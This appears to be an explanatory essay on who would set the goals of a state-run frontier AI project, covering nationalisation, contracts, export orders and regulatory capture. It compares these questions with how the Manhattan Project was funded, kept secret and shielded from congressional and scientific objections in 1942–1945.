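# Whose goals a state-run AI project would serve, and what kept nuclear weapons programmes in check

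## What a state-run AI project is, and who could decide its goals

A state-run AI project is an effort to build the most advanced artificial intelligence, run by a government that either owns the project or directs it closely enough to set its aims. As of December 2026, the leading American developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, remain in private hands. Suppose a government takes over the one with the most capable system. The company's model specification sets out how the AI should behave and whose instructions take priority when they conflict, with the company itself at or near the top of the list. Someone would then have to decide who or what replaces the company on that list. It could be a ministry, a president's office, the general staff, the project's own director, or a statute, which officials would have to interpret.

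A state could gain control of an AI's goals gradually. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by jhallard, a former engineer at a leading AI company, describes a hypothetical case in which the US military obtains the newest version of Claude, Anthropic's AI, under a contract without the company's usual restrictions. The model still refuses requests that look like steps in an automated system for killing people. It also refuses to sort what appear to be intercepted English-language emails and phone calls, because it cannot rule out domestic surveillance. These refusals come from the model's training, so rewriting the contract does not remove them. The military demands a retrained version, Anthropic says no, and after a legal fight the company has to produce one. A military department, rather than the company, now decides whom the AI obeys, even though the state has not nationalised anything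 and no legislature needs to have voted on the change.

In the real dispute behind the invention, the Pentagon pushed back early in 2026 against Anthropic's two standing limits, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* treats this as a dispute over who may set limits on use.

### Forms of state control

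The simplest form of state-run AI project is one the government fully owns. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, published on Schneier on Security in August 2026, proposes that the United States turn the two companies into national laboratories under democratic control if they fail in the financial markets. Most of the difficulty is in ensuring democratic control, because a transfer of ownership determines who owns the chips, the buildings and the model, but not which part of the government gives the orders or how much the public learns.

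The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and the Apollo moon programme were American state projects of similar size, but they differed widely in who ran them and what they were for. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, put the annual cost of each at about 0.4 percent of US gross domestic product, or some $100 billion today. The army ran the Manhattan Project in secret for a single purpose, while civilians ran Apollo in public and its technology found many uses.

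A state could also own part of an AI company. In June 2026, President Trump said that a partnership with the AI companies "would be a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). A minority stake gives the state income and perhaps some votes. Whether it also gives the state any say over a model's goals depends on the terms of the shares.

American nuclear weapons laboratories use a different arrangement, in which the government owns the site and a university or company runs it. The National Academies' *Managing for High-Quality Science and Engineering at the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2013) describes how the government defines its needs and pays for the work, while the contractor works with it on solutions. The Energy Department Office of Science's *Management & Operating (M&O) Contracts* traces the model to the Manhattan Project. Congress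 kept it in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, and the department still uses it. Officials set the objectives and the controls on security, safety and spending, and contractors handle daily operations.

The weapons laboratories are among the contractor-run research centres that depend on federal money. Gallo (2026), in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, counts 41 of these centres under 12 agencies, with more than $31 billion of federally funded research in the 2024 financial year. This arrangement helps with staffing because many federal limits on pay and hiring do not apply to contractors. That would matter in AI, where, according to jhallard, the knowledge of a handful of researchers separates a leading company from a middling one, and those researchers can change employers at will. A government that wanted to own an AI project and keep its staff would therefore have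 good reason to use a contractor-run centre.

The arrangement also gives the contractor unusual access to sensitive government data and other suppliers' proprietary data. In return, federal rules require these centres to work in the public interest, be free of conflicts of interest and disclose their activities fully to the agency that sponsors them. But that agency pays for the work and wants its results, and disclosure to it does not by itself inform a legislature, let alone the public. The sponsor must also have enough expertise to judge what the centre does, which could be the hardest condition to meet for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time). These relationships also last a long time. Gallo notes that one Energy Department laboratory, Pacific Northwest, has operated under the same contract since 1964.

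A government can also leave a developer in private hands and control it by contract, licence or export order. A contract sets out what the state may do with a model it buys. A licence requires the developer to get official permission before releasing a model. An export order restricts who may receive a technology, and it can have wide effects. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts how, on 12 June 2026, one Commerce Department letter about access by foreign nationals led Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models from all users within hours, because it could not reliably determine its users' nationalities.

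On its own, such an order can keep a model off the market, but it does not tell engineers what to build. Officials can influence what engineers build by attaching conditions to lifting the order. A developer that has paid to train a model loses sales while the model is off the market, so it has a strong reason to accept changes in how the model behaves, and its competitors have a reason to find out what officials want before they start training their own. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* raises the possibility that an administration could secretly demand rules on a model's content as a condition of release. The article presents this as easy to imagine and gives no evidence that it has happened, but it would require only the power to withhold permission and the absence of public rules for using that power.

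AI companies also face pressure because they need government help with chips, electricity, building permits and access to foreign markets. The Cairo Review describes how American control could escalate from compulsory reporting to official permission for certain training runs and releases, and then to classified development and government priority over computing capacity. Seizure would be a last resort after those stages or after a crisis. China already steers its developers through registration rules, allocation of computing power, state purchasing and administrative guidance. According to The Cairo Review, Beijing can make a private laboratory work as a national asset while it remains nominally private.

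A serious objection is that coercion may damage the project the government takes over. In jhallard's fictional scenario, the forced retraining prompts resignations, investors become alarmed, and the government ends up controlling a company that has fallen behind. The scenario describes one possible outcome and doesn't show how likely it is. It also assumes that human researchers remain the scarce resource, which becomes less plausible as AI does more of the research. But it does show that a government can have formal authority over a project without being able to get results from it, and that skilled staff have some power even without legal authority.

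### Whose goals the project could serve

The public, in whose name any such project would run, acts through law. A legislature writes a purpose into a statute and approves the funding, and courts can hold officials to the statute. This process is slow and the wording is often vague, but it is the main way people outside the government can bind everyone inside it.

The head of government appoints the project's leaders and can usually dismiss them. In a democracy, that person has an electoral mandate but also wants to win the next election. The armed forces and intelligence services want an advantage over foreign rivals. The Cairo Review predicts that if frontier models become central to cyber operations, targeting or logistics, the state will demand assured access to them and the right to override their limits.

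The project's managers and contractors could also decide its goals. They want the work to continue and grow, and they understand the system better than anyone supervising them. In an AI project, this group includes the cloud companies whose data centres train and run the models.

Much of the time, these parties would want the same thing. The public's goals normally reach the project through a president who directs it within the limits of a statute, and an army that defends the country also serves the public. Problems arise when one party can use the project for a purpose that another would forbid.

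The Center for American Progress gives a hypothetical but plausible example of a conflict between a president and the public acting through law. Officials decide which "trusted partners" may use a new model before its general release, and shortly before an election they approve the president's party and leave out the opposition. The president's party then has exclusive access, meaning it can plan its campaign with AI far more capable than anything available to others. Because the list is secret, the opposition may never learn why it lost ground. The organisation is hostile to the administration it describes, but the example works equally well with the parties reversed. It also doesn't require the AI to malfunction, since the model does exactly what its authorised users ask.

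Concentrating AI in one national project makes this kind of conflict more dangerous but reduces the risk of misuse by outsiders. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) compare a US national project with continued, lightly regulated private development. They rate the risk of misuse by malicious outsiders as low under the national project and high under private development, because a single project can impose safeguards and limit the spread of the technology. They rate the risk that the world becomes stuck with a harmful regime as high under the national project and medium under private development. These ratings are the judgements of two researchers who favour an international halt to frontier AI, not measurements. Their reasoning is still sound, because when fewer people control the system, more depends on who those people are.

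### What counts as capture

Capture is the process by which a public body comes to serve its managers, contractors, political masters or overseers' allies instead of the public purpose set for it in law. The term comes from the study of regulators. New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* quotes a definition by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss. Under that definition, regulation is captured when it is consistently or repeatedly turned away from the public interest and towards the regulated industry "by the intent and action of the industry itself". A single bad decision does not meet that standard, and neither does a policy that enriches a company which did nothing to bring it about.

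A state-run AI project could be captured by more groups than a regulator could, including politicians. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* cites reports by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, which found that state-owned enterprises are still vulnerable to being used for political finance, patronage and personal enrichment. The findings are about state companies in general, and R Street uses them to argue against government control of any kind, but they show why a definition of capture that mentions only industry would be too narrow.

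The harder part is defining the public interest. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests looking for it in statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. On this view, capture is a departure from a statute's purpose in favour of a special interest, and it can be weak or strong. A policy can be inefficient or unwise without being captured.

This lets us distinguish capture from lawful policy that some citizens dislike. Suppose a legislature votes after open debate to build AI for the army. Many people detest the decision, and they may be right, but the project that carries it out is following the law. Suppose instead that the statute provides for medical and scientific research, but over several years the managers move most of the staff to weapons work because military contracts will pay for a bigger laboratory. The project has then been captured,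 even if the weapons turn out to be useful.

The line blurs when a statute says only "national security", which permits almost anything, or when an executive order alone creates the project, which may then have no statutory purpose to depart from. Special interests can also shape the statute itself, which is why Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture covers regulation "in law or application". Comparing a project's conduct with the statute will miss that kind of capture, so it also matters how the statute came to be written.

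Accusations of capture are also much more common than good evidence of it. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) discusses an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the new federal railroad commission, predicting that the commission would come to see things the railroads' way. The letter is evidence of what one interested man expected, not of how the commission later behaved, though scholars have quoted it ever since as proof of early capture. Similarly, if a weapons laboratory gained from a decision, that is a reason to investigate, but showing capture takes evidence that the laboratory pushed for the decision, that its efforts changed the result, and that the result departed from the purpose set in law.

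### Four checks and four questions

A check is a person, body or rule outside a project's own management that can learn what the project does and stop or change it. The record of such checks on nuclear weapons programmes begins in 1942. Those programmes combined state money, contractor-run laboratories, heavy secrecy and a science that few outsiders could follow, and a state-run AI project would probably share these features. The comparison is imperfect. Chessen and Martell stress that the Manhattan Project pursued a single use, whereas advanced AI would have countless uses. A bomb also isn't designed to obey particular people, so arguments about a weapons programme's goals were about which weapons to build, how many, and who could order their use.

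Civilian control gives officials who are not serving military officers authority over the programme. It limits the armed forces but offers little protection against a civilian leader who wants to misuse the project. Legislative control is the power of an elected legislature to fund, inspect, change or end a programme. Dissent by scientists has no legal force, so it works only when the project needs the people who object or when somebody with power listens to them.

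Secrecy rules, the laws and clearances that determine who may know about a programme, differ from the rest of the group because they both protect a project and hinder its oversight. They guard against spies and thieves, and they stop staff from giving the technology to whomever they please. But legislators cannot question spending they have never heard of, and those who hold a clearance cannot share what they learn with an independent expert who lacks one. A scientist who objects in public may be committing a crime. Secrecy already affects AI policy. In October 2026 the US government's framework for frontier models was still unpublished, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed which models the framework covers among the things outsiders did not know.

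Because a check can look strong in law and do very little, each one has to face the same four questions:

1. What did its holder know? A committee that learns of a decision after the event, or only from the project's own staff, is in a poor position to judge it.
2. Was the holder independent of the project? Someone who owes a career, a budget or a research grant to the programme may know everything about it and still not object.
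3. Could the holder stop a decision? Advice, however well informed, differs from a vote on the money or a signature that the project cannot do without.
4. Did that happen? A veto that nobody used may have deterred bad proposals or may have been an empty form, and telling the two apart takes evidence of what officials proposed, and what they dropped.

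## 1942–1945: How the Manhattan Project was paid for and directed

The Manhattan Project answered to one elected official, President Franklin Roosevelt, who committed the country to it in small steps. According to *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), the US Energy Department's own history, Albert Einstein told Roosevelt in a 1939 letter that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs and that Germany was supporting the research. Roosevelt set up a small committee to study this. In October 1941 he told Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research office, to find out whether a bomb was feasible and what it would cost, but to go no further without permission. Bush sent him a favourable report in November. Roosevelt returned it in January 1942, when the country was at war, with a handwritten "OK" and advice that Bush keep it in his own safe. That December, Roosevelt approved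 full-scale plants.

Below the president, a Top Policy Group set the broad direction. Its members were Vice President Henry Wallace, Secretary of War Henry Stimson, the army's chief of staff General George Marshall, Bush, and James Conant, the president of Harvard. The army took over construction in mid-1942, and in September it put Leslie Groves, the engineer officer who had built the Pentagon, in command of the whole effort. A three-man Military Policy Committee supervised him. Bush chaired it, with Conant as his alternate, and the other two members were a general and an admiral.

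Roosevelt, Stimson and Bush were all civilians, so the project was formally under civilian control, but they relied on Groves for much of what they knew. *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (Groves, 1945) explained that written reports to Roosevelt went by hand through Marshall and Stimson and then came back to Groves, who kept the only copies. The members of both committees also shared responsibility for making the project succeed, which made them poor judges of whether it should continue.

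According to Gosling, Groves and his staff had spent about $2.2 billion by the end of the war on plants and towns in Tennessee, Washington state and New Mexico and on university research. More than three-quarters of the spending up to March 1945 went on construction. The Clinton Engineer Works in Tennessee had about 79,000 workers that spring, while Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, had about 6,100. The whole project employed around 120,000 people.

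### Finding the money

In *Origins of the Nuclear Black Budget* (2011), Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, quotes Bush's advice to Roosevelt at the end of 1942. Bush wrote that defending the project before an appropriations committee would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy", so the president should ask Congress for money to spend at his own discretion. Bush also doubted that any such committee would believe the bomb was more than science fiction. Secrecy therefore kept the news from Germany and also spared the project a vote it might have lost.

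At first the War Department used money that Congress had already granted to the army under general headings, such as the Corps of Engineers' budget and "Expediting Production", a fund that Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson supervised. Patterson described the practice in the War Department's *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945). When he and Marshall asked for more, they told a House subcommittee, in closed session and off the record, that a secret project required the large sums.

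By early 1944 the project had outgrown this method. Its leaders expected to need at least $600 million for the next financial year, and Roosevelt told Stimson, Bush and Marshall to brief the leaders of both parties. *Security and the Manhattan Project*, an official history by the National Counterintelligence Center, describes two meetings. On 18 February the three men met the Speaker of the House, Sam Rayburn, in his office, along with the majority leader, John McCormack, and the minority leader, Joseph Martin. Stimson explained the project's history and cost, Bush explained the science and the bomb's likely destructive power, and Marshall explained its place in the strategy for winning the war. The legislators pledged their full support and promised to get the money through committee without revealing its purpose.

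In June, Stimson and Bush repeated the briefing for four senators: Alben Barkley, Wallace White, Elmer Thomas and Styles Bridges. The senators promised to keep silent and to prevent public discussion. Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, an interview with the *New York Times* reporter Catie Edmondson, adds that one senator was invited by telephone an hour beforehand and told not to let even his staff know where he was going. Thomas later recalled that he had never heard of fission before the meeting.

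Congress then approved about $800 million for the bomb in a military spending bill, under the heading "expediting production". Edmondson read the floor debates in both chambers and found that nobody had questioned the item.

Statecraft's introduction counts eight informed legislators, while Edmondson says "seven or eight" at one point and seven at another. Seven is the better figure, because Groves listed seven by name in April 1945 and the same seven attended the two briefings. Counts may vary because a larger number sat on the subcommittees that heard Patterson's hints, and so knew that a costly secret project existed. Congress then had 531 members, so nearly all of them voted on the money without knowing what it would buy.

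Even the seven had few records of their own. The Carl Albert Center's *The Legislative History of the Atomic Bomb Development* (1944) is an archive entry for a letter from Senator Thomas, who had helped to arrange the funding, to General Groves, who spent it. Thomas asked Groves to help explain how the project could have used so much money without the knowledge of Congress.

### Two attempts to look inside

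Harry Truman, then a senator from Missouri, led a committee that investigated waste in war spending. In late 1943 a *Washington Post* columnist reported that the committee would soon examine a half-billion-dollar War Department project in Washington state. This was the Hanford works, which made plutonium for the bomb. The Office of Censorship, which ran a voluntary code for the wartime press, had the story withdrawn before it spread widely. At one point the committee decided to visit the site. The War Department refused, Stimson wrote to the committee, and Truman let the matter drop.

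Albert Engel, a Republican congressman from Michigan, was harder to put off. He sat on the House subcommittee for military appropriations and, according to Edmondson, visited army sites at his own expense to look for waste. In his memorandum of February 1945, Patterson warned Stimson of a "growing restlessness and impatience" in Congress. About a year earlier, he had talked Engel out of visiting the Tennessee works. Members had heard from constituents about the size of the works and the expensive housing, but could learn nothing officially. Two weeks before the memorandum, Patterson had told another House subcommittee that the project had already cost $1.2 billion and had declined to answer several further questions, and the subcommittee had not objected.

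Engel did object, telling Patterson and Groves on 24 February that he had a duty to ask what the War Department was spending public money on and would demand an investigation unless he learned more. Patterson replied that he did not know the nature of the project himself, but that Bush and the country's most capable firms backed it. He also reproached Engel for dictating a letter on the subject to a stenographer.

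The House was due to debate the money within days. Patterson advised Stimson to show Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads, thinking this would satisfy Engel "for the time being". Stimson and John Taber, a senior Republican on the Appropriations Committee, then persuaded Engel not to object on the floor, in return for a promise that he could see some of the outlying installations.

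In May 1945, with President Truman's approval, Engel, Taber and three other members of the committee spent two days touring the Tennessee works with Groves and his deputy. The National Counterintelligence Center reports that they came back satisfied and ready to support the next budget. Groves wrote that they had asked whether he needed more money, but Edmondson warns against taking his accounts at face value. She found no record of what Engel thought. No senators toured a site until after Japan's surrender.

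### Who was allowed to know

Groves called the compartmentalisation of knowledge "the very heart of security". The rules gave each person only as much secret information as their job required, if any. Employees worked in small teams that could not inspect or discuss one another's work. Managers split up blueprints so that nobody could infer the whole from a part, and divided orders for raw materials among several suppliers. A 1943 agreement between Los Alamos and the Chicago laboratory that worked on plutonium named the people who could exchange information and barred them from sharing details such as the project's timetable. Workers at one uranium plant received a plausible but false explanation of what they were making. Many employees first learned the truth from radio reports of the bombing of Hiroshima.

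Scientists complained that keeping people in separate compartments slowed the work. The physicist Leo Szilard told Congress after the war that the bomb could have been ready eighteen months sooner if people in different compartments had combined their findings. Groves believed the rules made people more efficient by keeping them to their own tasks. Neither man could test his claim. James Franck, another physicist on the project, disliked the policy but conceded that the army had to be strict, even though this wasted a great deal of talent and time.

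Groves applied the same rule to the executive branch and to Congress, and held that nobody should have access because of rank or office alone. This kept out overseers, because "need to know" meant needing the information for a task within the project. A legislator who wanted to decide whether the project should exist had no such task and so did not qualify for access.

The secrecy extended to the vice presidency. Wallace had learned of the uranium research in July 1941, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project* (2018), but Truman, who succeeded him in January 1945, was briefed only after Roosevelt died on 12 April. Truman was therefore poorly prepared to take command of the project, although Wellerstein notes that as a senator he had picked up some idea of its goal and had passed it on to a constituent.

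### From Germany to Japan

Roosevelt began the work because he thought the United States could not risk Hitler alone having an atomic bomb. According to Gosling, an Allied intelligence mission dispelled that fear in 1944. In his memorandum of 23 April 1945, Groves told Stimson that American forces had just captured most of Germany's missing uranium and that a German bomb no longer seemed possible in this war. He did not treat this as a reason to reconsider the project, and wrote that its primary mission was to make bombs for use against Japan, which had always been the expected target. He predicted a first bomb by about 1 August and estimated that the project would cost $892 million in the next financial year.

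Groves did not say when Japan was chosen or who chose it. His "always" is consistent with Roosevelt's original fear, since the United States could have built the bomb in case Germany did and still have planned to drop it elsewhere. Groves also had a reason to present the matter as settled, because he was writing eleven days after Roosevelt's death, when a new president might have reopened it. Whoever first settled on Japan belonged to the small group made up of Roosevelt, Stimson, Groves and the two committees. Congress as a body had no part in the choice. Britain had more formal say than Congress, because Roosevelt had agreed with Winston Churchill at Quebec in August 1943 that neither country would use the bomb against a third without the other's consent.

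Truman inherited the plan and let it go ahead, after Stimson had brought him the views of the Interim Committee, an advisory group. The State Department's *Editor’s Note* on the 1945 Potsdam conference quotes his memoirs, in which he wrote that the final decision on where and when to use the bomb was his. His journal leaves some doubt about what he thought he was deciding. On 25 July, Truman (1945) wrote that he had told Stimson to aim at soldiers and sailors, not women and children, and that the target would be "a purely military one". Twelve days later the bomb destroyed Hiroshima, a city full of civilians. In an interview with the American Institute of Physics (AIP), Wellerstein said that this entry, more than any other document, made him doubt that anyone had briefed Truman in detail on how the army would use the bomb.

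### The wartime defence

The men who ran the project had good reasons for working this way. They believed they were behind Germany, where chemists had discovered fission. Gosling argues that secrecy freed Groves from normal political considerations and let the project put hundreds of millions of dollars into unproven processes, without the pilot plants that any manufacturer would have built first. A congressional committee might well have refused to pay for that in 1942. The legislators who heard about the bomb in 1944 agreed at once, which suggests that Bush's fear of Congress was exaggerated by then. But they had assurances from Marshall in person, or at least from his department, and plants were already under construction, neither of which Bush could have offered when the bomb was still a laboratory idea.

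Espionage was also a real danger. Investigators found about a hundred instances of it, and the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014) reports more than 1,500 inquiries into unauthorised disclosures. Legislators could be indiscreet too, as Truman was in his remark to a constituent. Edmondson recounts Rayburn's story of catching one of the seven telling a reporter about the money and asking the reporter, as a good American, not to print it.

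No evidence emerged during the war of German or Japanese spying on the project. The serious leaks went to the Soviet Union through people with access to the laboratories, such as the physicist Klaus Fuchs and an army sergeant, David Greenglass, so keeping Congress ignorant did not prevent them. Aftergood (2014) points out in *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* that officials writing the project's internal history in 1944 wrongly believed they had stopped any substantial loss of information.

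The strongest argument for the Manhattan Project's legitimacy is that an elected president was in charge. Roosevelt knew the project's purpose and could have ended it. But he was also its chief sponsor, so he could hardly serve as an independent check on it, and voters who re-elected him in 1944 could not judge a project they had never heard of. He could also exclude even his own advisers. In the Atomic Archive's *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944), Bush wrote that he was "much disturbed" to learn that Roosevelt had negotiated with Churchill over the project's postwar future without consulting the American group.

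The answers to the four questions are different for the seven legislators. They did not depend on the project for their careers, three of them led or spoke for the opposition party, and they could have blocked the money. But they knew only what the men asking for the funds told them, and because they had promised to keep silent, they could not consult an independent physicist or engineer. They never refused a request, and they helped to keep their colleagues from asking questions.

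Engel knew less than they did but got further, because he had made no such promise. His only power was that he could speak in the House. Stimson and Groves took that threat seriously enough to visit the Tennessee works on 10 April 1945 to prepare, in the words of the official history, "for future trouble with Congressmen". They prepared to show the plants to visitors, and the schedule for the bomb did not change.

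## 1944–1945: What the project's scientists objected to, and what came of it

Many of the Manhattan Project's scientists knew far more about the bomb than Engel or the seven informed legislators did. Some had joined because they feared a German bomb, and as that fear faded they had reason to ask what the work was for. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, was one of the first to act on that question.

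### Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

In *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat recalls Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, then American allies. The remark shocked Rotblat, but he stayed until late that year, when he learned that Germany had given up its own bomb project. He then asked for permission to return to Britain.

James Chadwick, who led the British team, took Rotblat's request to leave to the intelligence chief at Los Alamos, who showed him a thick file of allegations that Rotblat planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. Rotblat had broken a security rule by meeting someone in Santa Fe, but he could disprove the rest. The intelligence chief conceded that the file was worthless but still forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving, and they settled on a cover story about Rotblat's wife, who was still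 in Poland. Rotblat sailed on Christmas Eve, and none of the colleagues his objection might have persuaded had heard it.

Rotblat published this account only in 1985, and warned that he had left out personal matters of some importance. Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, reports the view of Andrew Brown, Rotblat's biographer, that Rotblat's superiors also pushed him out. Groves did not want foreign scientists carrying secrets around the world after the war, and a row over French members of the project gave Chadwick a reason to remove everyone who wasn't British from his team. Rotblat may have wanted to leave just when it suited his superiors to let him go. If so, his departure is weak evidence of how the project would have treated a scientist it wanted to keep.

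Rotblat also asked colleagues why they had stayed. Most often they said they were curious to see whether the bomb would work. Others expected it to save American lives in the war with Japan, and some who agreed with him feared for their careers. In his judgement, most scientists had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let other people decide how to use it. These are one man's recollections after forty years, but they fit the timing of the first organised objection, which came in June 1945, a month after Germany surrendered.

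### The Interim Committee and the Franck Report

By then Stimson had set up the Interim Committee to advise him on atomic policy. Its members included Bush, Conant, Under Secretary of the Navy Ralph Bard and James Byrnes, who would soon become secretary of state. A Scientific Panel of four physicists advised the committee. They were Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence, Los Alamos director Robert Oppenheimer and Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago plutonium laboratory.

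The Department of Energy's *Debate Over How to Use the Bomb* describes the committee's meeting on 31 May. Lawrence suggested that a demonstration might persuade Japan to surrender. The others objected that the bomb might fail, that the Japanese might shoot down the plane or move American prisoners into the area, and that a demonstration would waste the shock of a first attack. They agreed that the army should drop the bomb without warning on a war plant surrounded by workers' homes, and Stimson gave Truman this advice on 6 June. The committee gave its advice even though, according to its secretary, Gordon Arneson, Stimson had never asked it whether to use the bomb. Arneson later told Johnson (1990), in *R. Gordon Arneson Oral History Interview*, that Stimson considered that a matter for himself and Marshall to take to the president.

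Compton told his Chicago staff about the committee's work on 2 June, and they decided to offer a second opinion. A committee of seven, led by the Nobel laureate James Franck and including Szilard and the chemist Glenn Seaborg, finished its report on 11 June. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argues that the United States could not keep its monopoly for more than a few years, because scientists elsewhere already understood the basic physics. A larger American stockpile would not bring safety either, since an enemy that feared being outnumbered would be tempted to strike first. The remaining option was an international agreement, which depended on trust. A country that had secretly built such a weapon and suddenly used it on a city would struggle to persuade others that it wanted the weapon abolished.

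They therefore proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. The United States might then use it against Japan if the United Nations and the American public approved, perhaps after an ultimatum. If an international agreement seemed hopeless, they thought it better to delay even the demonstration, because other countries would start racing to build their own bombs the morning after it. They expected those countries to need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

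Compton forwarded the report, which was addressed to Stimson's committee, on 12 June with a covering note. Burr (2005), in *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*, writes that Compton urged Stimson to study the report but raised doubts about its recommendations. Kirstein (2001), in *False Dissenters*, is more critical, writing that Compton's note presented the report as a call to outlaw any use of the bomb in war, warned that delay would cost lives, and left out the conditions under which Franck's group would have accepted an attack. George Harrison, Stimson's assistant, repeated the error in his summary for Stimson on 26 June. A military censor also inked over parts of the text. Where the scientists had written that the decision should not be left "to military tacticians alone", the censor substituted a milder phrase about military tactics.

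The Scientific Panel had already given Stimson its answer in a two-page report dated 16 June, *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945). The panel told him that their fellow scientists were "not unanimous". Some wanted a purely technical demonstration, while others thought immediate military use would save American lives and improve the prospects for peace. The panel sided with the second group. It could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use", but it recommended telling the Soviet Union, France and China about the work beforehand. On 21 June, the Interim Committee confirmed its earlier advice.

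Bard then changed his mind. On 27 June, he proposed warning Japan a few days before any attack, holding talks, and offering an assurance about the emperor. Burr notes a dispute over whether Bard put this to Truman in person. Bard later denied doing so, and the White House appointment logs support his denial. He had no more success than the scientists in Chicago, even though he sat on the committee and had direct access to Stimson.

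### The petition that stopped in Stimson's office

Szilard had helped start the American bomb effort by drafting Einstein's 1939 letter to Roosevelt. In the spring of 1945 he sought a meeting with Roosevelt, who died before it could take place. He then took his arguments to Byrnes, who rebuffed him, and in July he turned to a petition.

Szilard's first version of the petition, dated 3 July, called atomic bombs a means for "the ruthless annihilation of cities" and opposed using them at that stage of the war. He sent it to colleagues at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and at Los Alamos. His covering letter (Szilard 1945, *Szilard Petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*) compared scientists who kept silent with Germans who had failed to protest against the Nazis, and argued that the scientists would have less excuse. Oppenheimer stopped the petition from circulating at Los Alamos. At Oak Ridge, eighteen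 scientists signed an amended version that asked for an explicit warning about a new weapon. Two others wrote a counterpetition accusing Szilard of endangering the project's secrecy.

Szilard softened the text to attract more support. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), is dated 17 July. It asks Truman to rule out using atomic bombs unless the United States has published detailed surrender terms and Japan, knowing them, has refused. If Japan does refuse, it asks him to decide himself whether to use them, in light of the moral responsibilities involved. Seventy people at the Chicago laboratory signed, including the physicist Eugene Wigner, the director of the biology division, research assistants and an army staff sergeant. Of the seven members of Franck's committee, only Szilard and J. J. Nickson signed.

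In Kirstein's account, Szilard passed the petition to Compton with a letter dated 19 July. The signed copy was in a separate envelope, and he asked that it be opened only by people authorised to open the president's mail. On 24 July, Compton wrote about the petition to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, Groves's deputy, claiming that Szilard had first tried and failed to get signatures against any use of the bomb. Nichols wrote to Groves on 25 July, the day the army completed its order to bomb Japan, and a military courier took Groves the papers. Groves kept them for about a week and sent them to Stimson's office on 1 August, five days before the bomb destroyed Hiroshima. Officials there decided that sending them to the White House would serve "no useful purpose", particularly as Truman was abroad.

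Truman's absence is a poor explanation for holding back the petition, because Stimson's office was in touch with him that same week. *The Secretary of War (Stimson) to the President*, a cable of 30 July, asked Truman to approve the public statement about the bomb and said that a special courier would bring him a copy. The courier, Arneson, flew to Potsdam with the statement. Kirstein also identifies Arneson as the author of the War Department notes that gave Truman's absence as a reason.

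Groves, meanwhile, kept Szilard under surveillance and looked for ways to act against him. He wrote to Winston Churchill's science adviser, who had once employed Szilard, to ask about a past meeting (Groves, 1945, *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945*). Officials later compiled lists that rated the petition's signers as "important" or "not important". Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, infers that the lists were for retaliation, but Kirstein found no evidence of a purge.

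### The Chicago poll

Compton also had the laboratory's opinion measured. At his request Farrington Daniels, a senior member of the laboratory, gave the questions to eight section chiefs, who showed them to some of their staff. In his memo to Compton, Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, reports that 150 people voted, about two-thirds of the academic staff in the sections polled. That implies an electorate of about 225, while Ptak (2008) puts it at about 250. The voters had five options:

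| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use the bomb in whatever way would most effectively bring prompt surrender at least cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| 2. Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| 3. Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
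| 4. Hold a public experimental demonstration but withhold military use | 16 | 11% |
| 5. Keep the weapon as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

Opponents and supporters of the bombing can both cite these results accurately, because 83 percent wanted a demonstration of some kind (options 2, 3 and 4) and 87 percent were willing to see full military use if Japan held out (options 1, 2 and 3).

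The meaning of the result depends on what the 69 people who chose option 2 thought a "military demonstration" was. Kirstein points out that the phrase could mean a limited strike on a military target with few civilian deaths, but that people also used it as a euphemism for bombing a city. If they took it to mean bombing a city, the attack on Hiroshima was itself the demonstration, and 61 percent had chosen either that or immediate use. If they took it to mean a limited strike, only 15 percent had clearly endorsed anything like what happened.

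The poll was also hurried, with everyone voting in one afternoon. The section chiefs chose whom to ask, and none of the options mentioned publishing surrender terms, which was the petition's main request. The poll does establish that outright refusal was rare, since only 13 percent chose option 4 or 5.

### Why the objections changed nothing

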